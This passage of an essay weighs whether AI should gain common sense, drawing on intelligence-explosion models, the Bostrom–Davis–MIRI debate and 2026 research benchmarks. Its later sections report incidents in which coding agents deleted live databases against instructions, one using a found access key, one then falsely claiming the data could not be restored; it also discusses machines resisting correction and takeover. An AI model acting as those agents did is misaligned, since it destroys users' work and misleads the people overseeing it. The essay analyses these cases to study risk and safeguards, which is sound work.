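Let I stand for intelligence. While people do all the work, optimization power may stay roughly constant, and if recalcitrance is constant too, I rises linearly. Growth is faster once the system does much of the work itself. If its contribution is proportional to I and recalcitrance stays constant, then dI/dt = kI for some constant k, so I = I₀e^(kt), where I₀ is the starting level. This growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time.

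Growth runs away if optimization power rises faster than intelligence, or if each improvement makes the next one easier. Suppose optimization power grows with the square of intelligence, I, perhaps because a better system is cheaper to run and its developer can afford more copies. Then dI/dt = kI², which gives I = I₀/(1 − kI₀t). This formula reaches infinity at t = 1/(kI₀), when the denominator becomes zero.

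As a made-up example, suppose both systems start at I₀ = 1 with k = 1/18 per month, so that they improve equally fast at first. The exponential system doubles every 12.5 months and reaches about 2.7 after 18 months. The other reaches 2 after 9 months, 4 after 13.5 months and 8 after 15.75 months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the system's intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. If dI/dt = kIᵐ, growth is slower than exponential when m is below 1 and exponential when m equals 1, and I becomes infinite in finite time when m stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

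Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model has to fail before that point. One of Bostrom's own curves also goes to infinity at 18 months, and he acknowledged that recalcitrance would stop being constant as the system neared the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes this caution in its 2015 reply to Davis, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, and adds that Bostrom described his equations as "intended for illustration only".

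Cunningham and colleagues make the idea measurable by replacing intelligence with algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, efficiency improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

Their counterpart to m is the sum of two effects. The first is the effect of past discoveries on later ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors, this effect is well below 1 because ideas become harder to find. The second is the AI loop, in which better algorithms make more capable models and those models find better algorithms. If the sum exceeds 1, progress speeds up even without more researchers or computing power. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. In this model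 it might not, because the increasing difficulty of research, or a shortage of people, data or computing power, can cancel out the gain.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the loop is. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each one-point rise in the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest about 9% since coding agents appeared. This is evidence against an explosion already under way, but it does not rule one out soon, because both numbers are rough and the second has been rising.

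*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) offers a related test that shows more clearly where common sense might make a difference. It defines a reproduction number, R = χa/σ, similar to the one epidemiologists use for diseases. Here a is how much a given improvement in AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after checking and integration, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements amplify from one generation of AI to the next if R is above 1 and die away if it is below 1.

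Absurd errors lower χ because people have to find them and discard or repair the work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a = 0.2 and σ = 0.15. If half the potential gain survives, R is about 0.67 and successive improvements die away. If better judgement lets nine-tenths survive, R rises to 1.2 and successive improvements grow. Common sense could therefore raise R enough for improvements to grow, without making the model more brilliant.

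Burtsev's model also gives two reasons not to infer an explosion from a steep graph. More money, computers and researchers make progress faster without changing R, so fast progress alone doesn't show that AI is driving it. A period of amplification can also end, because σ rises as a line of research runs out of easy gains.

### Davis's objections and MIRI's replies

Davis thought Bostrom's survey of the routes to superhuman intelligence was the best he had seen, but he disagreed with what Bostrom inferred from it. His first objection was that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single number that can grow almost without limit. Processing speed and memory size are numbers of that kind, but nobody knows how they relate to the quality of thought. Davis argued that without this assumption, there is much less reason to expect a rapid climb from human to superhuman intelligence.

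MIRI replied that the single number is a convenience. Bostrom wrote that one could represent a system's abilities as a surface in a many-dimensional space. MIRI prefers a version of the argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, which depends only on programming ability. If people can build systems that program better than people do, those systems can build even better programmers, and other reasoning abilities that correlate with programming ability will improve too.

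Davis was right that machine intelligence is uneven, as the "jagged" systems of 2026 confirm. Chalmers's version of the argument allows for this, because a self-improvement loop needs only one ability that can be used to increase itself. Its weak point is the assumption that other abilities will follow. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to optimise AI systems, from broad ones, which matter across the economy, and show that narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones lag behind. A machine that developed this way would be superhuman at AI research but not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, though it might be able to work out how to acquire the abilities it lacked.

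Davis next objected to Bostrom's claim that a machine with human intelligence could become superintelligent just by getting faster and bigger. Davis argued that speed only saves time. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can do, but it takes ten times as long.

That is true of what the two machines can eventually compute, but MIRI answers that time is what matters in a contest. Bostrom had estimated that processing a million times faster than the brain's is physically possible. Scientists who thought at that speed could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour and 250,000 years of it in three months.

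MIRI admits that if a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, building the accelerator may take longer than the thinking. AI research has a similar bottleneck, because somebody has to train models and test them. In Burtsev's model, the time needed to develop a successor system limits the amplification no matter how fast the research goes. If R is 2 and each generation takes six months, an advantage can at most double every six months. MIRI makes the stronger case on whether speed would matter, but its figures cover only the speed of thought, so they overstate how quickly anything in the world would change.

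The objection about power is harder to settle. Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over nature. Davis countered that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

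MIRI answers partly by defining "intelligence" as the power to solve practical problems and shape the future, excluding physical strength. As MIRI notes, more intelligence then automatically means more power, but the definition is not evidence that researchers are building abilities of that kind. MIRI's other replies have more substance. An AI would not have to be omnipotent to gain a decisive advantage, since humans have one over chimpanzees despite being limited in many ways. The speed gap between circuits and neurons is also far larger than any gap between mammals. Evolution would have had trouble producing such a gap, so its absence from nature is weak evidence about what engineers can do.

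MIRI also imagines someone who travels a thousand years into the past with all of today's technology and gains enormous wealth and power. The traveller arrives with finished technology, whereas a fast-thinking machine would still have to get its inventions built. It could turn research ability into power this way, but it would need factories, money or people's cooperation, and others could intervene as it sought any of these. To get people to cooperate, it would also need common sense about other minds, which machines have been slow to acquire.

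Davis also believed that teaching a machine ethics is one of the easier problems in AI, which is a claim about motives rather than ability. Despite his doubts, he had no objection to restrictions that would stop AI research far short of human intelligence, like the guidelines biologists had drawn up for genetic engineering. He did not expect such restrictions to affect AI research in the foreseeable future, but he wrote that in 2014, when machines were far from doing their own research.

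Davis had assumed that building a generally intelligent machine requires solving computer vision. MIRI also replied that developers might build a blind one and ask it to solve vision for them. The same could be true of common sense. If so, the timing of superintelligence depends on the abilities a machine needs to automate AI research, and common sense affects it only if it is one of them.

### Superhuman research with uneven common sense

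The events of 2026 give a partial answer. In October, OpenAI released an AI-produced, computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The same month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* refuted two standard assumptions about the difficulty of certain computing problems. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

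Davis's review recounts Bostrom's story of a machine that seizes the resources of the galaxy to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis has now been proved without such a takeover. This shows that great mathematical ability can come without the power to take over, though it does not refute the story, which concerns a far more powerful agent. Mathematics also requires little common sense. Its terms have exact definitions, and a computer can check a finished proof, so a model can discard its own bad ideas without knowing how everyday objects behave.

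*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. Each of its eight tasks set an open-ended problem in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results but wrote no code. The same agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always ran the experiments, on a single graphics processor with a limit of 40 hours of processor time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task was the standard.

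Each model's score measured how efficiently it used computing time. If an expert needs 20 hours to reach a certain result and a model needs 10, the model scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost about US$282, compared with US$9,123 for an expert, including salary. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that. The quality of the final result, regardless of the time taken, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

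Together with the proofs, this shows that machines can surpass experts in important parts of research before they have complete common sense. That further weakens premise 1, that powerful general AI needs common sense.

Models still do some parts of research badly. Jaffe and Sherburn found them worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human participants first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any single improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. When the researchers hid how they would score the work on four of the tasks, which is closer to ordinary research, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 submissions the researchers classified contained a truly new component. The experts' submissions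 contained none either, so this result reflects the tasks as much as the models.

TasteVal assigned every participant a problem, but choosing the problem may be the harder part of research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic found a similar weakness with TASTE, a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Human researchers agreed with the preferred proposal about 77% of the time and Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

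It is debatable whether these failures show a lack of common sense. Scientists have to learn the habit of repeating an experiment to see if a result holds, and most people with plenty of common sense have never heard of it. Even fewer people know which political question is worth a year's work. But Mythos 5's difficulties with nuanced instructions and setting priorities are closer to failures of everyday common sense, and they raise the old frame problem of telling which facts matter. Progress on common sense would probably fix some of these failures but not others.

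Even partly fixing these failures could matter a great deal, because they keep laboratories dependent on people. Jaffe and Sherburn added their results to the model of Cunningham and colleagues, which had left out the choice of experiments. With that included, the loop sustains itself across most of the plausible range, provided that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Adding the new measurements to a second forecasting model moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call both calculations naive extrapolations, because both assume that a trend from small tasks with quick feedback also holds in the largest laboratories.

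On this reading, common sense matters little for whether AI can speed up AI research, which it already does, but it could matter much more for whether that research can eventually run without people. This makes premise 2 more plausible for the abilities that let a machine set its own direction and catch its own mistakes than for more facts about everyday objects such as cups and carrots.

### Missing abilities as protection

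Anthropic stated that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, which they considered far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

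This is some of the best evidence for restraint. If the models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, anyone who removes a limitation also removes some protection, even if they only want to stop robots from making mistakes like serving cockroaches. The review does not show that a lack of common sense is what keeps the models safe. METR's tests of Mythos 5 suggest that it is one of several limitations that do, since a model that misreads instructions and loses sight of what matters would also have trouble carrying out a long plan against its developers' wishes.

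The protection may not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had extensive access to non-public data for the review. If AI systems are close to automating AI research, they may also help developers remove the systems' remaining limitations, and a pause in work by human specialists in common sense would then gain less time.

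## The harm done by machines that lack common sense

The limitations that may stop today's models from carrying out a dangerous plan also cause accidents. In 2023, a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street because it misjudged what was happening, not because it was pursuing a harmful goal. Advocates of common sense cite accidents like this one. Their best argument concerns control, because nobody can safely leave decisions to a machine that has no reasons for what it does and cannot take advice.

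### Reasons and advice

In their 2022 book, Brachman and Levesque say a trustworthy autonomous machine must have reasons for what it does and accept advice. They argue that both depend on common sense.

A machine has a reason for an action, in the sense needed here, when something it knows about the world produces the action. The robot waiter puts aside a glass with a dead cockroach in it because it knows that dead cockroaches disgust people. Without that knowledge, it would pour the wine. Anyone who understands this can predict what the robot will do if it finds a dead wasp in the glass. TechTarget describes the usual practice as looking for a plausible explanation after a system has done something strange. Such an explanation may be wrong, in which case it doesn't help people predict what the system will do next.

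A passenger might tell a driver who is new to the area that the town allows no right turns or that something is odd about a certain traffic light. Brachman gave these examples of advice in his other interview with TechTarget, and complained that nobody could tell a neural network such things. He later told the Institute for Experiential AI that a system has to isolate the particular belief the advice concerns, and that he found it hard to see how networks of the current design would do so.

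People who give advice also seldom spell out what to do. Suppose the manager tells the robot waiter that the guest at table four is driving home. The manager doesn't mention wine or glasses. To act on this advice, the robot has to know that wine makes people drunk, that drunk drivers crash, and that the guest would probably still like something to drink.

Machines that meet neither requirement might be tolerable if people knew when they would fail. Brachman told TechTalks for *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem* (2022) that people are fairly predictable, especially to those who know them, and that this predictability lets others trust them. A machine without common sense makes its mistakes at the edge of its training, where nobody can foresee them. It also cannot notice that what it is about to do is absurd and stop itself. These failings don't matter in a program that only plays chess,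 but they matter a great deal on a public road, where odd things happen all the time. Levesque gives the example of a squirrel at the roadside holding a thimble, which a driver will probably never see but would immediately know is harmless.

In their 2021 paper, Brachman and Levesque call systems that lack common sense "fragile, inscrutable, incorrigible". The word "incorrigible" links their argument to the debate about superintelligence, but it covers two different problems. Their machine can't be corrected because it can't use what people tell it, whereas Russell's superintelligent machine understands the correction and has a reason to prevent it. Common sense remedies the first problem but could make the second worse.

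Language models have since met part of the demand. A user can now type advice in ordinary English, and the model will usually follow it, without the explicit symbols that Brachman and Levesque thought a machine would need. But the model is not guaranteed to follow the advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed the car wash question when its instructions were part of a long prompt.

### Household robots and self-improving machines

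Marcus and Davis, who also wrote the 2015 paper with the robot waiter, made the safety case to a wider public in the *New York Times*. *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (Marcus and Davis, 2019) argued that machines need a basic grasp of time, space and causality before anyone puts them to work in a house. Its example is Rosie, the robot housekeeper in the cartoon *The Jetsons*. A young child who has never seen a cheese grater can work out why the holes have sharp edges and which part to hold. The AI systems of 2019 could name the grater but could not connect its shape with its function, and a housekeeper with that defect would be dangerous around knives and hot pans.

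Marcus and Davis thought that the same understanding would remove some fears about superintelligence. Bostrom had imagined a powerful machine that is told to make paper clips and turns the world into them, people included. They replied that he was extrapolating from mindless systems, which can calculate correlations but cannot form the idea of harm. A machine that understood time, space and causality could follow a general instruction such as Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm.

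Marcus and Davis are right that an order not to harm anyone is useless to a machine with no concept of harm. But Bostrom's machine is a superintelligence, so it would know what its factories were doing to people. The danger comes from its objective, as Russell said in answer to Brooks. Marcus and Davis write that machines with understanding "can be programmed to follow" the law, but most of the alignment problem is working out how to do that programming.

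In *Common Sense Is All You Need*, Latapie (2025) defines common sense broadly, as the ability to learn from context, adapt one's reasoning and interact with an environment while starting from little prior knowledge. He says all animals have it. His main example is the industry's scale for self-driving cars. At level 4, a car drives itself within certain areas or conditions and may need a remote human when something odd happens. At level 5, it drives anywhere without help. Latapie argues that if cars lack common sense, developers can keep spending more on data and computing and still never reach level 5.

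He then applies the argument to machines that improve themselves. In his view, people who fear superintelligence really fear intelligence without common sense. He expects that a machine without common sense might amplify its flaws with each improvement, whereas one with it would understand why safety rules and human oversight matter and would improve itself responsibly.

Latapie offers no experiment to support this last claim, and his own definition counts against it. If all animals have common sense, having it does not make a creature respect human wishes. A fox that works out how to open a henhouse door has learned from context and adapted its reasoning, but it will still kill the hens. His forecast that scaling would stall short of autonomy has also held up poorly in software, where by June 2026 agents could complete some programming tasks that would take people weeks.

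### Three failures and their causes

An accident supports the case for building common sense into machines only if common sense would have prevented it. Sometimes the better explanation is that nobody had limited what the machine could affect, or that the machine had the relevant knowledge and acted anyway.

In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked her family's Alexa speaker for a challenge. Alexa read one from a web page that told her to push a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. According to Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet*, the idea apparently came from a TikTok craze from the previous year. The girl's mother, Kristin Livdahl, was in the room, and nobody tried it.

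This is the clearest case of a machine lacking everyday understanding. The girl wanted a challenge and the page described one, but apparently nothing in the system checked what would happen if a child held a coin against live metal. An adult reading the page aloud would have seen the danger and stopped. A limit on the system would also have worked. Amazon said it had quickly fixed the error, and Tom's Guide suggested letting users switch off suggestions from the web altogether, which would not require the system to understand electricity.

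The best-known case of 2025 is harder to diagnose. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. By his eighth day he was complaining of unauthorised changes and made-up data, though Tom's Hardware reports that he still seemed positive about the tool. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The code survived. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the working system (Fortune, 2025), and had repeated the instruction several times, according to the AI Incident Database.

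When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without authorisation, "panicked" when its queries came back empty, and violated explicit instructions. This confession is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. Read literally, it describes a machine that understood its instructions and violated them anyway, but a language model can write a fluent account of its motives whether or not the account is true. The agent's next statement, that Lemkin could not restore the data, was false, as he then restored it.

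The agent had the rule in words, since it could restate it afterwards, but as Levesque had warned, reciting a principle is not enough. The public record does not show whether the agent failed to recognise that the freeze covered its command, or recognised this and went ahead. The system clearly lacked a limit that would have prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". The company responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its recovery tools and developing a mode in which the agent can plan but not act, though none of these measures gives the agent more common sense.

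A similar accident happened a year later with a much stronger model. In July 2026 the Russian site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live environment for a test one and destroyed the database in it. The model then reported that it was to blame. Backups restored only part of the data, and SecurityLab treated the accident as a lesson about the risks of unlimited permissions.

Here the machine seems to have misidentified where it was working. Human engineers make the same mistake when they type a command into the wrong window, so the accident is weak evidence that the machine lacked something all people have. Still, a sensible person would have checked before doing something irreversible. Such a check is close to what Brachman means by common sense, but a permission system that refuses the command is also close to it.

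An earlier case from 2026 suggests that knowledge can also make an accident possible. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then apologised. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a post on a programmers' forum, adds that the agent was doing a routine task for a startup called PocketOS when it came across an access key in the code. It used the key to reach the live database, then deleted it and the backups.

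If Smith's account is right, the agent acted on its knowledge of what a key is for, but not on the fact that finding a key doesn't give you permission to use it. An office cleaner who found the key to the safe would know both. A machine with neither piece of knowledge would have left the key where it was. Researchers who add common sense a piece at a time could therefore make a machine more dangerous before they make it safer.

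Such failures are no longer rare. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counted 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in a high number. We also can't calculate an accident rate from this count without knowing how many tasks went well.

### Harm that people can undo

Advocates of restraint can accept all of this and still object that these harms are very different from those a superintelligence could cause. Nobody touched the penny to the plug, and Lemkin got his data back. After the San Francisco accident, Cruise recalled its entire fleet, TechTarget reports. It could do so because the cars had no means of resisting, whereas nobody could recall a superintelligence that had escaped control.

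The harm in the software cases is usually recoverable, but there are exceptions. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described how an agent with access to the production server wiped a finished season, erasing months of work, so the show could not air. A pedestrian's injury cannot be undone by restoring a backup. Harm may also spread beyond a single accident, because thousands of customers run copies of the same model. If GPT-5.2 gets a question wrong ten times out of ten, it will probably get it wrong for everyone who asks.

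Even so, the difference in scale is enormous, as a made-up calculation shows. Suppose that better common sense in machines would save 1,000 lives a year for ten years, or 10,000 in all, and that an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill all eight billion people. On average, the work then costs more lives than it saves if it raises the chance of that catastrophe by more than

10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000125,

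or one in 800,000.

Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, and the same calculation would count against almost any work that makes AI more useful. The result also depends entirely on whether the work raises or lowers the risk. If Latapie is right that common sense would make a self-improving machine safer, the work lowers the chance of catastrophe, and the calculation supports building common sense into machines just as strongly. Anyone who reasons this way should care much less about how many accidents machines cause today than about whether premise (c), that common sense would make a powerful machine safe, is true. The accidents are little evidence on that question, since none of them involved a machine that could have resisted correction.

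### Withholding autonomy instead

A developer can follow Brachman's rule against releasing autonomous systems without common sense either by adding the common sense or by leaving out the autonomy. Brachman mentions tethered robots for exploring undersea and searching earthquake rubble, which let a person see what the robot sees and control it. Marcus and Davis state the choice explicitly, writing that developers can either keep the current kind of AI and "greatly restrict what the machines are allowed to do" or try to build machines that understand the world well enough not to need such restrictions.

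Replit took the first course. Much of the advice to businesses takes the same approach, including TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), which covers limiting agents' autonomy, containing their failures and recovering from their mistakes. These measures bring no one closer to superintelligence, and companies can adopt them immediately.

Having a person watch the machine is not enough, because even a supervisor who notices the trouble at once can be too late to stop it. The PocketOS database was gone in nine seconds. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported an alleged accident in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted about 466 files a second. Safeguards have to be in place beforehand, such as separate copies of the data or a rule that a person must approve any irreversible action.

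Levesque answers that it is impossible to know in advance everything that will happen and write it down in a manual. This is a strong objection to lists of forbidden acts. Amazon could block the penny challenge after Livdahl reported it, but the Web contains plenty of other dangerous ideas. The objection is weaker against limits on what a machine can reach, because an agent with no access to the live database cannot delete it, even in a way nobody thought of.

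Some machines cannot do their jobs under such limits. A self-driving car is heavy and has to drive near pedestrians. A remote operator can help when the car is stuck at a light, but may be too slow when someone falls in front of it. The case for building common sense into machines is therefore much stronger for cars and household robots than for software agents, even though software agents account for most of the recent accidents.

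Advocates of building common sense into machines can also argue that companies will deploy machines without it. Brachman predicted this, and the 2026 accidents support his prediction. If machines are going to run unsupervised anyway, it is better that they understand what they are doing. But companies that ignore a rule against deploying machines without common sense are unlikely to wait for researchers to supply it. Brachman's prediction supports making the rule binding at least as strongly as it supports doing the research.

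### Cost, context and disagreement

Stankovic asks whether researchers should build common sense into AI and raises practical doubts that hold even if superintelligence never arrives. His best example is an assistant for ambulance crews. He would start with a language model, train it further on medicine and then on the vocabulary of emergency work, and add formal rules, such as never giving a certain drug to a diabetic. Two kinds of reasoning would then supply some common sense. With abductive reasoning, the assistant would offer several plausible explanations or responses. With defeasible reasoning, it would withdraw a conclusion when new facts arrive, for instance when a patient being treated for dizziness goes into cardiac arrest.

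Such an assistant might suggest giving oxygen, starting a drip and having the patient stand up. The third suggestion may be nonsense, and Stankovic relies on the crew to notice. His design includes common sense and also keeps the assistant from acting on its own.

The first doubt is that extra reasoning takes time, memory and power, and an ambulance crew needs its answer immediately. Considering context takes even more. To give sensible advice about one patient, a system may need the person's age, other illnesses, prescriptions, allergies, state of mind and nearest hospital. It may also need to keep all of this up to date and work out how each item affects the others.

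Stankovic also asks what good it would do to accept this drawback when people often disagree about whether an answer makes sense, as Whiting and Watts found. He concludes that a system would have to learn each user's own common sense. In a city's control room, for example, a traffic engineer may want the plan that shortens journeys while an environmental engineer wants the one that reduces pollution, and both plans are sensible. Learning each user's common sense raises problems of privacy and consent, and leaves open when a machine should overrule a user whose common sense is wrong.

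These doubts matter least where the safety case is strongest. Hardly anyone would defend touching a coin to a live plug or driving on with a person under the car. Brachman told the Institute for Experiential AI that he suspects most people, whatever their culture, would agree on a core of common sense. The dangers of electricity and heavy vehicles surely belong to that core. Disagreement matters more for a machine that gives advice about family quarrels or decides what counts as polite.

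Stankovic ends by recommending common sense built for a particular field, which he considers helpful and feasible, while a general solution is probably out of reach. In another of his examples, an agent looks after an elderly person living alone, and in an emergency it can call an ambulance or turn off the stove by itself. A designer can safely let the agent turn off the stove even if it doesn't understand everything else in the kitchen, because turning it off by mistake spoils a dinner, while leaving it on may burn the house down.

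## Whether a machine that understands people will respect their wishes

An agent that looks after an elderly person has to know that a forgotten pan can set the house on fire. A superintelligence would know this and far more, yet in the best-known stories about its dangers it misunderstands a simple request. Yampolskiy (2012) described this puzzle in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*: "Superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess commonsense." The singularity means an intelligence explosion and whatever follows it.

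In Yampolskiy's example, scientists tell a superintelligent machine to "make all people happy". Anyone would take this to mean providing things such as health, money, love and good entertainment. The machine might instead kill everybody, because then nobody would be unhappy. Or it might operate on everyone's brain, surgically fix a smile on every face or give everyone a daily mixture of drugs, depending on which is quickest or cheapest. A machine that sees nothing wrong with these plans seems to lack common sense, which makes it hard to see how it could outwit eight billion people who object.

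Advocates of building common sense into machines can use the puzzle to defend premise (c), that common sense would make a powerful machine safe. If a machine must understand people before it can threaten them, and if understanding them leads it to respect their wishes, the machine in these stories cannot exist.

### Too clever to misunderstand

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) gives the fullest version of this defence. The nanny is a machine that is built to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore objected that the story needs the machine to be too clever for anyone to stop and also to believe that kindness might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. He wrote that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine that proposes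 it superintelligent.

He took up an older dispute between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Yudkowsky imagined a neural network that had learned to recognise happiness from pictures of smiling people. The network might also classify tiny molecular smiley faces as happy, so a superintelligence built to produce whatever the network classified as happy might fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard replied that such a machine would be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

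Loosemore traced all these stories to an assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that follows the doctrine treats its conclusions as settled, even when people point out that they are absurd. But a superintelligence would know that some of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors, that it cuts searches short for lack of time, and that changes to its reasoning software can have unexpected effects. The nanny story works only if the machine doesn't care when its programmers tell it that the drip is the result of such an error. Loosemore thought that a machine that knew it was fallible but acted as if it were infallible would notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

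Loosemore predicted that the machine would turn into a system in which huge numbers of simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. In such a system, no single badly worded goal can control all behavior, because the rest of the system's knowledge constrains its effect. He cited the roughly seven billion living humans as working examples, and found no working examples of the logical machines in the stories. The 2014 paper says that the redesigned machine would be safe, but the version he posted as *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* says only that it would be less unstable and "(probably) safer".

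The contradiction is less complete than Loosemore thought, because doubting a conclusion is different from doubting a goal. The nanny can accept that the drip may not produce the most pleasure and still have pleasure as its goal. The programmers' protest shows that they are upset, but it is evidence of a mistake only if the machine's goal refers in some way to what they meant.

Loosemore proposed adding code to check the machine's plans against what the programmers said they wanted. Yudkowsky had worried that a machine designed to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore pointed out that this machine would have skipped the check, which was supposed to come before any action. He was right that "ask first" is a different and better instruction than "maximise approval". But then the safety comes from the check, which somebody has to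 design and make binding, and not from the machine's intelligence.

Davis reached a similar conclusion from the observation that a master manipulator must understand morality. He could not see what would be technically hard about getting a machine that understands morality to follow it. He proposed that developers pick some admirable people who are now dead, whose biographies the machine will have read on the Web, and instruct it, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people have to be dead so that the machine cannot change their minds.

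Davis saw three advantages in this rule. People acquire part of their moral sense in the same way, the rule rests on fixed facts and so is unlikely to produce bizarre results, and anyone can understand it. He meant it as a minimum standard and would not have used it for everyday decisions. A machine that followed it might make many poor choices, but it would not exterminate or enslave anyone.

Bostrom wanted a superintelligence to look for a better morality than ours, but Davis thought this was dangerous. He recalled the King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels*, who judges humans to be odious vermin, and said he would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700. If the machine is to be guided by people now dead, much depends on which people are chosen, since many admired men of 1700 saw nothing wrong with slavery.

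The rule also requires a great deal of common sense. Somebody who died in 1910 had no opinion on deleting a database, so the machine would have to infer what they would have thought if they had understood databases. Davis admitted that his proposal was impossible until machines had a very powerful understanding, but said the same was true of all Bostrom's solutions. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, he said he still disagreed with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell about how hard it would be to give a machine safe ethical principles.

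### Understanding a motive without sharing it

MIRI replied that a machine could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. A con artist, for example, may understand a widow's loneliness well and use that understanding to rob her. Davis's point about manipulation therefore shows only that a manipulative machine would know what people value.

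To test Davis's rule, MIRI considered a simpler one, that a machine should do what Gandhi would want. If programmers write the rule into the machine before it is intelligent, they have to define "Gandhi" and "want" in code, and they will probably get the definitions wrong. If they wait until the machine is intelligent enough to know what the words mean, they need an earlier safeguard to ensure that it takes on the task honestly.

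They also couldn't easily check its answer. Anyone can see whether a computer vision program is getting better at telling cats from dogs, but people disagree about ethics. A machine also has a reason to improve poor vision, which gets in its way, whereas bad ethics need not make it less powerful. MIRI found the idea of using the dead interesting, and noted that Bostrom too wanted a machine to learn its values from something fixed at a particular time. But it expected loopholes and thought the idea would need other safeguards, such as a machine that accepts correction.

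Part of this reply is out of date. Language models learn about Gandhi and wanting from the text they train on, so nobody has to define either word in code. Developers can now write Davis's rule in plain English and expect a model to apply it sensibly to most cases. The problem of honesty remains, and Yudkowsky says it was always the main one. In a note added in 2024 to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, he rejected the claim that he or MIRI had ever expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the complexity of those values matters because of what it takes to get a machine to want them.

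The orthogonality thesis is the philosophical basis for separating knowledge from wants, and Russell's answer to Brooks also relies on it. Orthogonal axes on a graph are at right angles, and a position on one doesn't determine the position on the other. Bostrom claims that intelligence and final goals are related in this way, with a few exceptions. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

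The standard theory of rational choice makes the separation explicit. An agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

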